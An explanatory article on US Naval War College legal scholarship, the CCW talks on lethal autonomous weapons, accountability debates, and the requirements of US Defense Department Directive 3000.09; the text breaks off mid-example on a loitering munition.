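# Naval War College legal scholarship and the US and allied positions on lethal autonomous weapons at the UN weapons convention

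## What are the Stockton Center and the CCW, and what is the dispute about?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once switched on, can pick out and attack targets without further action by an operator. The US Department of Defense adopted this definition in November 2012 in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Since 2014 governments have been discussing in Geneva whether such weapons, which they call lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), need new international law. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The United States does not support a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Two lawyers at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, did not support one either, and in 2013 they published a long legal reply to the campaign for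 a ban. Their department is now the Stockton Center for International Law.

### The weapons and the law that applies to them

The definition is broad enough to cover a weapon that many warships already carry. The close-in weapon system is a radar-directed gun that shoots at incoming missiles when little else can stop them. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) explain in *Out of the Loop* that a crew can program the gun to detect and engage missiles automatically, using parameters such as speed and altitude. In that mode nobody on board selects the individual missile, but people have already set the parameters and judged the threat serious enough to switch the gun to automatic.

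Lawyers and officials usually sort weapons by what the human does. With a human "in the loop", an operator chooses the target, as a pilot does before firing a homing missile. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects targets while an operator watches and can override it. Schmitt and Thurnher's examples are two missile defense systems, Aegis at sea and Patriot on land. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets without human input. The US definition of autonomous weapons covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons, so it is much broader than the phrase "killer robot" suggests.

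The Geneva talks ran for more than a decade without an agreed definition. In December 2025, the *Rolling Text* (2025) of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS described a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no human intervention in those tasks. A system would still count if an operator had set the target parameters beforehand. Under that draft, a ship's gun in automatic mode would appear to be a LAWS. Nearly 130 countries agreed a text in September 2026, as AFP reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Türkiye joined them but stated, according to a United Nations transcript, that it took the characterization as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. A definition of this sort settles what the talks cover but leaves open which of the weapons, if any, states should give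 up.

No treaty has rules specifically for autonomous weapons. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), places general duties on whoever carries out an attack, and a few of its terms come up constantly in this debate.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality means that even when the target is lawful, an attacker must not strike if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack are the practical steps that support both duties, such as verifying the target, choosing a weapon and time of attack that will spare civilians where feasible, and calling the attack off if the facts change.

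Those duties concern attacks, but the law also rules out some weapons altogether. It is always unlawful to use an indiscriminate weapon, meaning one that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. A rifle is not indiscriminate, though a soldier can use one to commit a crime. Before fielding a weapon, governments carry out a weapons review, a legal check on whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.

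The best-known written versions of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 of the protocol covers weapons reviews. The United States never joined the protocol, but Schmitt and Thurnher note that most of its core rules on the conduct of attacks reflect customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

The ship's gun poses little difficulty here, because something approaching a warship at the speed and height of an anti-ship missile is very probably a missile, and there are usually few civilians nearby. A machine searching for fighters in a town would pose much more difficulty, and it was this kind of machine that alarmed Human Rights Watch.

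### "Losing Humanity" and the demand for a ban

On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report. It called on all states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons through a binding international treaty and national laws. Human Rights Watch accepted that the weapons did not yet exist, but cited predictions that they could arrive within 20 to 30 years and wanted a preemptive ban, with the treaty in place before any country had them in its arsenal. Schmitt and Thurnher disagreed with nearly all of the report but credited it with starting "a lively and important debate".

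The organization used "fully autonomous" to mean weapons with no human in the loop and weapons whose human supervision is so limited that it hardly counts. For the second category, it cited Jeffrey Thurnher, then an Army major, who had written that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". The report described automatic defences against incoming munitions, like the ship's gun, as precursors and did not include them in the proposed ban.

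Human Rights Watch's legal argument was that robots could not obey the law of war because obeying it takes human judgment. For example, a soldier has to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening enemy fighter, which requires understanding what the other person intends. The organization thought a robot could not do this, and could not weigh proportionality for the same reason. It also invoked the Martens Clause, an old provision that it read as prohibiting weapons contrary to the "dictates of public conscience".

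Other objections had less to do with the rules of attack. Robots feel no compassion, so a dictator could turn them on a population without fearing a mutiny. Leaders who risk none of their own soldiers might go to war more readily. And if a robot killed unlawfully, there would be nobody suitable to punish. Human Rights Watch considered the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the robot itself. It found it difficult and arguably unfair to hold any of the first three liable, and pointless to put the robot on trial.

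The claim about distinction is a forecast of what machines will be able to do, so better technology could in principle prove it wrong. Schmitt and Thurnher challenged it on this ground, calling a ban premature while the weapons were still at the design stage. The accountability argument, however, would still apply if the machines improved greatly, because even a very accurate weapon will sometimes kill the wrong people, and someone then has to answer for it.

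According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, a coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began work in April 2013. The next month Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, urged countries to adopt national moratoria. That November the parties to the CCW agreed to take up the subject.

The dispute since then has been narrower than the campaign's slogans imply. Human Rights Watch (2021) summarized the governments' positions: "States agree that this body of law applies, but disagree about its adequacy." Some governments hold that the existing rules are enough, provided states review their weapons and commanders answer for how they use them. Others want new binding rules, often through a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental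 organizations that have called for a preemptive ban on LAWS.

The parties agree that the law of war applies to lethal autonomous weapons, but that agreement settles less than it might seem to. According to UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*, a chronology by the UN's disarmament office, they affirmed at their 2021 Review Conference that nobody must use such a weapon if it is inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of being used in accordance with the law of war. Everyone could accept that because it is already true of every weapon. It is harder to agree on how much a commander needs to know before sending a machine that usually picks the right target to search an area that no human has looked at for several hours. Those who trust existing law would leave the answer to the commander's duties of precaution and proportionality, while those who want a treaty would write at least part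 of it down.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The states that drew up the CCW designed it so that parties could add restrictions later. The convention is a framework treaty, adopted in 1980 and in force since 1983, that contains general provisions. The restrictions are in protocols attached to it, and any party may propose a new one. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind after a war. States join each protocol separately, so membership varies. In July 2023, when the convention had 126 parties (it now has 128), 119 had accepted the first protocol and only 97 the fifth.

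The laser protocol matters in this debate because it is an actual case of a preemptive ban under the CCW. The parties adopted it in 1995, before anyone had used the weapon.

The parties to the CCW first discussed autonomous weapons at informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. Despite its name, the group is mostly a meeting of government delegations. It is open to every party, and the International Committee of the Red Cross and campaign groups also contribute papers. The group agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019. In 2021 it met for 20 days but adopted no substantive report.

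The GGE cannot make law. It reports to the parties, who decide what to do next at their annual meetings or at the review conferences they hold every five years. Its most recent mandate, reproduced in the *Final report* (2025) of the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW, gave it ten days a year to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so delegates could draft the substance without first deciding whether it would become a treaty or something non-binding. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair later told delegates that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

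The CCW makes decisions by consensus. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) defines consensus as the absence of any formal objection. This differs from unanimity because a government can dislike half of a text, say so for the record, and still let it through. But if even one government formally objects, the proposal fails, because there is no vote to overrule it. In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, the disarmament committee voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted at its eightieth session.

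The CCW's consensus rule rests partly on habit. Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, traces it to the 1980 conference, where delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. The convention requires parties to adopt new protocols the same way they adopted the original, and they have treated the 1980 decision as the precedent ever since. UN lawyers advised in 1995 that this precedent was not binding and that the parties could choose another procedure. Rosert proposed a two-thirds majority. The GGE's mandate, however, expressly requires it to work and report by consensus.

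Single states and very small groups have used this power. At the 2021 Review Conference, Russia and Cuba blocked an Irish proposal merely to hold informal consultations on incendiary weapons (Human Rights Watch, *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament*, 2021). The annual meeting in November 2024 had to proceed informally after Russia objected to the role of observers (Varella, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, 2024). On 16 November 2026, the opening day of the Seventh Review Conference, Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda in another dispute over observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026).

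Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the CCW. When the CCW could not agree to ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, willing governments negotiated both bans elsewhere, in 1997 and 2008. Human Rights Watch has recommended the same for autonomous weapons, either through a separate process or through the General Assembly. But such a treaty would bind only the countries that join it, and the United States joined neither of the earlier two. The reason to stay is that a CCW text has been accepted by the military powers building the weapons, although getting their agreement usually means weaker wording. The 2026 conference did decide to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument, as AFP reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

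### The Stockton Center for International Law

The Naval War College educates officers and has taught international law since 1884. Its founder, Admiral Luce, called the subject an "indispensable branch of the great study of war", according to *Summer at the Stockton Center* (U.S. Navy JAG Corps, 2017). The Stockton Center now carries out the college's work in international law. It is named after Rear Admiral Charles Stockton, who lectured at the college in the 1890s, wrote the first code of the law of naval warfare, and was the college's president from 1898 to 1901.

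When the debate over autonomous weapons began, the Stockton Center was called the International Law Department, and Michael Schmitt was its chairman. The U.S. Naval War College's *NWC announces* (2014) records that the college renamed it the Stockton Center for the Study of International Law in April 2014. By November 2018 the college was using the present, shorter name. The older Stockton Chair is a single professorship, which the secretary of the Navy named after Admiral Stockton in 1967.

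The Stockton Center for International Law is a department within the U.S. Naval War College's Center for Naval Warfare Studies, according to the college's page about it. Its civilian and military professors do research, teach, give legal support to wargames, and advise the fleet and other parts of the Department of Defense. The Stockton Center is the primary review authority for the *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, the manual on the subject for US naval forces. The college also says the Center's analysis shapes legal interpretations affecting American and partner forces around the world, but this is the college's own claim and is too general to show influence on any particular policy.

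The Center's journal, *International Law Studies*, first appeared in 1895 and is the oldest international law periodical in the United States. It publishes peer-reviewed articles by outside experts as well as the college's own people, so an article there may not be by Center staff. The staff also publish elsewhere. "Out of the Loop", for example, appeared in the *Harvard National Security Journal*.

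They also write in their own names. Schmitt chaired the department when "Out of the Loop" appeared, and Thurnher, by then a lieutenant colonel, was a military professor in it. But according to a note on the article's first page, the views are theirs alone and do not necessarily represent those of the Department of Defense or any other government entity.

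## What did Naval War College lawyers argue, and how was their work connected to US policy?

Schmitt and Thurnher thought Human Rights Watch had confused two questions that lawyers treat separately: whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, whatever its target, and whether someone has used a lawful weapon unlawfully. Biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops, whereas a crime committed with a rifle does not make rifles illegal. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a shorter reply published in February, concluded, awkwardly for the campaign, that if autonomous weapons really could not meet the standards Human Rights Watch cited, customary law already made them unlawful, even without a treaty.

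### Why autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful

The law of war prohibits indiscriminate weapons and weapons that cause combatants needless suffering. Autonomy has little to do with suffering, or with whether an attacker can contain a weapon's effects. For example, an autonomous drone that spread plague would be unlawful because of the plague, not because of its autonomy.

The main disagreement is about aiming, because Human Rights Watch doubted that machines could tell soldiers from civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher replied that a weapon breaks the aiming rule only if, given its intended use, it can never attack military targets without putting civilians at excessive risk. They cited as precedent the Scud missiles Iraq fired during the 1990–91 Gulf War. Scuds were too inaccurate to hit a military target inside a city reliably, so firing them at cities was unlawful, but an army could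 lawfully fire one at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, a machine that cannot recognize civilians could be lawful where there are no civilians.

"Intended use" still limits which weapons are lawful. A machine designed to attack people in towns is unlawful in itself if it cannot tell fighters from civilians. A machine designed for empty places does not need that ability, but its users must be able to confine it to those places, and arguably to a set period, because few places stay empty.

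Schmitt and Thurnher also doubted that human oversight was as good a safeguard as Human Rights Watch believed. In 1988, the computers on the USS *Vincennes* correctly showed an Iranian airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack and shot it down. The case is good evidence that people under stress can misread accurate data, but it doesn't show how often an unsupervised machine would have made mistakes in the same situation.

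### One drone in a desert and in a town

To see how the rules on attacks would apply, suppose an army buys a drone that can circle for six hours and attack armored vehicles, which it recognizes by shape, heat and engine noise. It can count the people near a vehicle but cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Before launch, an operator sets the search area and the maximum number of bystanders the drone may put at risk for one tank. Nobody approves the strikes after launch.

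A commander first sends the drone to attack a tank column in a desert with no settlements. The attack easily satisfies distinction, because any armored vehicle there is almost certainly military, and proportionality, because the commander expects no civilian harm. To satisfy the requirement of precautions, the drone must still use every sensor that would improve identification. If a surveillance aircraft could confirm the column's position before the attack, the commander must send one unless the risk to it or the need for it elsewhere is too great. On Schmitt and Thurnher's account, this attack is lawful even though the drone has no concept of a civilian.

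Now the tanks withdraw into a town and the commander wants to launch the same drone. It still recognizes tanks, but the people beside one might be its crew or civilians queuing for bread. The law presumes that a person is a civilian if a reasonable attacker would hesitate over their status, so the drone should probably count everyone as a civilian.

The operator's preset number then limits how many civilians an attack may kill. Schmitt and Thurnher accepted such limits if they were either very conservative or adjustable, and suggested that "valuing an enemy tank at one civilian would generally be reasonable" in intense fighting. If even one civilian death would be excessive in the circumstances, the commander must not launch a drone whose limit is fixed at one. A single number is also crude, because destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops brings a much greater military advantage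 than destroying one parked far behind the front. Schmitt and Thurnher expected later systems to adjust for such differences.

The duty of precaution could rule out the drone before anyone considers that number. The commander must not use it if a crewed aircraft could destroy the tank with less harm to civilians, at least the same odds of success, and no serious risk to its crew. If the drone targeted people instead of tanks, sending it into the town would be a war crime, because it cannot identify whom it is attacking.

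In both places, people make the legal judgment, and they make it earlier than they would with an ordinary weapon. Programmers and operators express that judgment in numbers, and the commander then decides whether those numbers suit the particular place and day. Schmitt and Thurnher called the order to launch the "decisive juncture". The drone's own calculations only determine when it holds fire or asks for guidance. They therefore considered the phrase "out of the loop" misleading.

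The lawyers acknowledged that as more time passes after the last human input, an attack the commander did not foresee becomes more likely and the decision to launch becomes less reasonable. Six hours matter little in an empty desert, but in a town, a market could open in the fourth hour. They proposed no limit in hours, which leaves the hardest part of the question to the commander's judgment of what is reasonable.

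### The case against a ban, and how it has aged

Schmitt and Thurnher called a ban premature because "no such weapons have even left the drawing board", and they thought it could lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose an autonomous drone would kill two bystanders and a crewed aircraft would kill five, and that proportionality would permit either attack. While the drone is available, the duty of precaution obliges the commander to use it. If a treaty bans the drone, the attack that kills five becomes lawful. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that machines will sometimes do better than people. In 2013 that was a forecast, as was Human Rights Watch's opposite view.

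They gave little weight to the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. They wrote that states gave up little by accepting it, because lasers that blind temporarily can generally do the same military job.

The "drawing board" claim is now outdated. Even in 2013, it depended on excluding supervised systems such as Aegis and Patriot, which had been in service for years. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) pointed to the Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that can circle for up to nine hours and attacks enemy radars matching its settings. By March 2026, the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) described autonomous weapons as proliferating among the major powers.

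So the argument for waiting until the weapons exist mostly no longer applies. The argument that autonomy does not in itself make a weapon unlawful never depended on it. The Harpy targets radars, which are far easier to recognize than fighters in civilian clothes, so its existence does not resolve the doubts about using autonomous weapons in towns.

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, made a more durable argument against a ban. They expected autonomy to arrive in small steps. A robot might at first alert an operator, who would decide whether to fire. In a later version, the operator could only veto an attack, and in a still later one, the robot would fire by itself unless it predicted too much civilian harm. The hardware would barely change, and a programmer could remove the human role from a supervised system. An inspector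 would therefore have to know how an army staffs its weapons and trains their operators, which armies seldom reveal. They concluded that a ban would be easy to evade and would give an advantage to states that stayed out or cheated.

The College's journal, *International Law Studies*, published all three, but none of them worked at the College. Anderson taught law at American University, Waxman taught law at Columbia, and Reisner had headed the Israeli military's international law department.

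They also wanted to develop the law, and proposed work at three levels: an international instrument, national policies that governments publish as far as secrecy allows, and detailed guidance for manufacturers and armed forces. The instrument might list what a commander must know before launching a weapon, or require an override or a minimum standard for sensors. It could be a new CCW protocol or a manual written by experts. But they wanted states to compare practice informally first, because early treaty talks tend to lock governments into positions.

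### Can a machine weigh proportionality?

Human Rights Watch objected that proportionality takes human judgment, and Jensen quotes a computer scientist, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who raises a related problem. He points out that a learning system needs precisely labeled examples, while the legal terms may be vague on purpose so that commanders can use their judgment. Schmitt and Thurnher quote the legal scholar Markus Wagner, who expected the rules to confine autonomous weapons to "the rarest of circumstances".

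Schmitt and Thurnher conceded much of the point. Software can estimate civilian harm, and US forces already use a standard method for doing so, but Schmitt and Thurnher thought machines were unlikely to judge military advantage well any time soon. They argued that machines do not need to, because a human sets the limit and orders the launch. They added that the law requires only that soldiers be reasonable and should not require more of machines. Anderson and colleagues observed that many military lawyers doubt whether soldiers can truly apply the test either.

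Jensen, a professor at Brigham Young University, went further in the same journal. He argued that the rules on precautions require a certain analysis but do not require a human to perform it, so a machine that performed it equally well would comply. The International Committee of the Red Cross reads the same rules as requiring judgments by the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. Jensen replied that states have not agreed on any such requirement. That is a fair answer to the claim that a prohibition already exists, but it does not show that a machine can perform the analysis, and he grants that a state may not field one that cannot.

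These two defenses put different demands on the weapons review. For Schmitt and Thurnher, the reviewer assesses the weapon for its intended use and generally leaves proportionality aside, because a commander will judge it later. If the machine itself is to apply the rules, someone must first test whether it can, so Jensen wants rigorous reviews, repeated for systems that keep learning after they enter service. His defense depends on those tests, and Anderson and colleagues warned that complex systems may be impossible to predict fully in advance.

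### Who answers for an unlawful strike?

Schmitt and Thurnher rejected the claim that nobody would be accountable for what an autonomous weapon does, because people still program and launch it. In their view, anyone who programs it to commit war crimes is guilty of them. An operator who sends a weapon that cannot recognize civilians into an area where civilians and fighters mix is guilty of an indiscriminate attack, and so is the commander who orders it. Superiors who knew of the crime and did nothing are also liable. Designers are liable only if they built the system to commit a war crime.

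*War Torts*, an article on accountability for autonomous weapons, treats commanders' liability of this kind as the easy case. The hard case is when a machine commits what amounts to a serious violation although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Suppose the drone in the town has passed every test, but a freak reflection makes it mistake a school bus for an armored carrier. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that criminal responsibility requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, which are hard to prove when a machine behaves unpredictably. Schmitt and Thurnher's promise of accountability for "recklessness or criminal misuse" does not cover the bus example, which involves neither.

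The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replies that soldiers make mistakes too, and argues that machines would aim more accurately because they lack human biases and negative emotions. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) disputes his claim of better targeting. Heller's comparison is reasonable under criminal law, since a pilot who makes an honest and careful mistake is not a war criminal, but it is reassuring only if the machines actually make fewer mistakes.

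Jensen denied that there was any gap. The treaty rule on precautions binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and he read this to cover commanders at every level and the people who develop, review and approve the weapon. He borrowed an example from another scholar, Merel Ekelhof, in which a pilot bombing through cloud has never seen the target and relies on a targeting team, its lawyer and the aircraft's computer. In such a case, responsibility is already spread among many people. But having a duty to take care does not make someone guilty, and in the bus case all these people may have done their duty. Jensen's list is also wider than that of Schmitt and Thurnher, who dismissed the idea of prosecuting ordinary designers.

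Kraska (2021), the chair of the College's Stockton Center, argued in *Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict* that there is no accountability gap because a commander is always directly and individually accountable for the weapons used. He meant more than criminal trials, since commanders answer to military and civilian superiors who can impose political and institutional penalties as well as legal ones. A navy can remove a captain whose ship runs aground without proving a crime, and an army could treat a commander who launched a drone the same way.

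Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, made a related case for administrative accountability (inquiries, sanctions and reforms), reasoning that criminal law's intent requirement may often rule out prosecution. This seems the best available answer to the bus case, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks an unlawful killing calls for a criminal conviction. It also depends on institutions' willingness to punish their own senior people. Wagner, in *The Dehumanization of International Humanitarian Law*, observed that in the past front-line personnel usually answered for such acts and their superiors almost never did.

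Some military lawyers also think the present rules fall short. Jenks, a former chief of the Army's International Law Branch at the Pentagon, and Roff argued in *AI Enabled Weapons* (2022) that the theory of command responsibility "will need to shift". Scharf and Bazzy proposed adapting command responsibility and the law on accessories in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (2026).

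*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), published by a Defense Department institute in Hawaii, is more optimistic. It argues that human decisions under fire have always been opaque, whereas AI systems can record the information they considered and the options they rejected. Such a log would help investigators show what a commander knew, but it could not prove a guilty mind if nobody had one. Anderson and colleagues had also already conceded that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how some systems behaved.

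### What connects the work to US policy

"Out of the Loop" cannot have shaped the original Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012, six months before the article appeared. Thurnher had already written on the subject, and the article cites a September 2012 interview at the Naval Research Laboratory. There was therefore time for contact with the directive's drafters, but neither fact is evidence that any took place.

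The footnotes show only the College borrowing from the Pentagon. Schmitt and Thurnher took their definition from the directive and quoted its rules at length. They also cited Pentagon talking points for answering queries about the directive, which they listed as "on file with author". They had good access to the Pentagon's explanation of its policy and used it to defend a position the Pentagon had already taken.

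Later authors did much the same. Anderson and colleagues used the directive's definition and praised its publication as a step in the right direction. Jensen cited the Law of War Manual, the Pentagon's guide to the subject, and a US working paper from the Geneva talks. Citations of these articles in the manual or in US working papers would be better evidence that they influenced policy, though officials may also cite an article to support a view they already hold. All the articles appeared before the Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, so they could have affected the revision, but the timing alone doesn't prove that they did.

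Employment is a closer connection to US policy. Schmitt, Thurnher and Kraska held posts at a Navy college, and Thurnher was a serving Army officer. Given the disclaimers, their articles should not be read as official policy. But the disclaimers are weak evidence of independence, because the journal prints similar ones for outside authors. Jensen's article has one, and so does Buchan and Tsagourias's article on autonomous cyber weapons (2020). Both articles came from a NATO cyber defense center project.

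The Stockton Center also brings scholars and officials together. Its December 2020 conference included a panel on whether there is an "accountability gap", according to the program, the U.S. Naval War College's *Disruptive Technologies and International Law* (2020). Dickinson, a former special counsel to the Pentagon's general counsel, spoke on that panel alongside Li Qiang, a Chinese military law scholar. An adviser to the Army's top lawyer chaired the panel on AI and the law of war, and the Royal Air Force's legal service co-sponsored the conference. Two weeks earlier, the Center held a public panel on autonomy with NATO's cyber defense center, according to the U.S. Naval War College's *Autonomy* (2020).

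Government representatives also attended a two-day workshop on AI that the Center ran with Harvard Law School and the Red Cross. In its account of the workshop, the U.S. Naval War College describes the Center's research as meant "to inform and advise" leaders throughout the US government, and lists British and Japanese officers among its faculty. These events make it likely that officials knew the scholars' arguments, but they do not show that anyone changed a policy because of those arguments.

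Agreement is much easier to document than influence. In May 2019 Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, said there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system", and that human control should not be an end in itself. Jensen quoted this the next year and said he was echoing it. Anderson and colleagues had written something very similar in 2014, five years before Ney, when they urged states to stay neutral between human and machine and to judge each by how well it complied with the law. But Ney credits no scholar in the passage Jensen quotes, and government lawyers working from the same treaties could easily have reached the same view on their own.

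## What does the US directive require, and what does "appropriate levels of human judgment" mean?

Ney's view that human control is not an end in itself matches the Pentagon's written policy. The latest public version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. Most of the text covers how officials should classify and test weapons, and which weapons need approval from the department's top officials.

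### How the directive classifies weapons

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects an individual target or a "specific target group". The weapon may do nearly everything else, such as finding possible targets, tracking them, choosing when to fire and homing in. Many guided missiles are semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets. The directive calls it operator-supervised if someone can stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

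Much therefore depends on what counts as a specific target group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as one, but a particular model of tank does not. An operator who fires a missile at six tanks beside a certain bridge has selected the targets, while one who sends it to look for any tank of a given model has left the selection to the weapon.

### Testing, senior review and the exemptions

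Every weapon the directive covers, including semi-autonomous ones, must pass realistic tests and a legal review. The tests have to give confidence that the weapon will work against an enemy who is adapting to it, and that it will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or get further input from the operator. Testers also look for unanticipated behavior and retest after software changes. The directive allows for some failures, since it defines minimizing them as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives.

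Autonomous weapons generally also need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. Three officials must approve each time. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The directive does not cover early laboratory research, as Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters in a briefing covered by Breaking Defense (2023).

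At the first review, officials check the design and plans to confirm that the weapon will allow appropriate human judgment, that it will keep its attacks within a set time and area, and that the design accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target. By the second review, tests must have shown how the weapon performs in realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Operators need training that covers its limitations, and lawyers must have finished their review. An approval does not cover a later version whose algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets are substantially different.

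Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms or occupied bases against very fast or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer does.

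Officials must document why a weapon is exempt, and the ordinary rules on testing and legal review still apply to it.

When the military need is urgent, any of the officials who sign these approvals may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver clause covers only that review, so on paper the general duties to test a weapon and check its legality still apply. But a waiver could put a weapon into service without three senior officials agreeing that its design leaves enough room for human judgment. According to the Congressional Research Service, the fiscal 2026 defense act now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

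The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though news reports have often presented it as a ban. Horowitz told the same briefing that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Even a machine designed to hunt people without supervision is not forbidden, though it would need both senior approvals and would have to pass the legal reviews. The directive also does not require a human to stay "in the loop", another common claim in news reports, which confuses judgment with control. The Congressional Research Service explains that the directive calls for human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and that this does not have to mean operating it by hand.

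### What "appropriate" means

The directive does not define "appropriate". The fullest official explanation is in a US paper from August 2018, which the Congressional Research Service quotes. The paper calls the word flexible because "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The right level can vary with the weapon, the domain and type of warfare, the operational context, and even between functions of a single weapon. For example, a crew might reasonably let a machine control when to fire at an incoming missile, but decide for themselves whether to switch on the automatic mode.

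People can exercise this judgment before launch. At the first senior review, officials check that commanders will be able to exercise it "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", and planning comes before launch. A commander who studies the intelligence on an area, decides that civilians are unlikely to be there, and limits the weapon to that area for one hour has exercised judgment over the use of force, even if nobody is watching when it strikes. Schmitt and Thurnher had also held that the decisive human judgment is made in the order to launch.

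This rests on the view, stated in the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, that the rules on distinction and proportionality bind persons and not weapons. On that view, lawyers should ask whether the person using a drone obeys the rule of proportionality. Asking whether the drone itself obeys it makes no more sense than asking the same of an artillery shell. The directive likewise places the duty to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war on the "persons who authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" these weapons.

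This makes it harder for a commander to blame the machine. It also makes predictability a legal concern, because people cannot judge an attack responsibly if they have little idea what the weapon will do. The directive's rules on training and clear displays are meant to help people anticipate what it will do.

Campaigners and many states prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which they usually read as requiring closer human control of each attack. Judgment applies to the decision to use force, which a person may make hours ahead based on what they expect to happen, whereas control applies to the attack itself. On the stricter readings of control, someone must be able to affect a particular strike using current information.

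In practice the standards overlap a good deal. The directive calls for limits on time and area, displays that operators can understand, and clear procedures for switching functions off, all of which a supporter of meaningful human control could also ask for. The standards differ most over a weapon that nobody can call back. The directive permits one if the senior officials are satisfied, but many supporters of meaningful human control would not.

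An obvious criticism is that "appropriate" can cover almost anything. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns that autonomous weapons raise. The official case for flexibility is a good argument against one rule for every weapon, since a crew that had to approve each shot might well lose its ship to a fast missile. It is a weaker response to the complaint that the standard has no minimum, because the Pentagon could have kept its flexibility and still ruled out some uses altogether, such as unsupervised attacks on people in towns.

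The minimum level of human judgment is whatever the reviewers will accept, and outsiders have little way to find out what that is. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons. Congress can learn more, because the law requires the Pentagon to report yearly to the congressional defense committees on approvals and deployments through 2029.

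### A ship's gun and a munition that loses its link

A warship's close-in gun in automatic mode counts as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon because the crew can intervene. It targets objects and defends a ship with people on board against attacks that leave only seconds to respond. A new gun of this kind would therefore be exempt from senior review, but it would still need testing and legal review.

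The exemption depends on how the navy intends to use the gun. If engineers changed the software to let the gun select people as targets, or removed the crew's ability to stop it, the gun would need senior approval. On an uncrewed vessel, it could qualify under the separate exemption for defending such vessels, as long as an operator somewhere could still intervene. Unlike the first exemption, this one does not require the attack to be fast or massed.

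One example is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area and dives onto a target. An operator normally watches its video and picks a vehicle. If the enemy jams the link to the operator, the munition searches a preset area by itself and attacks any vehicle that matches a certain model of tank.

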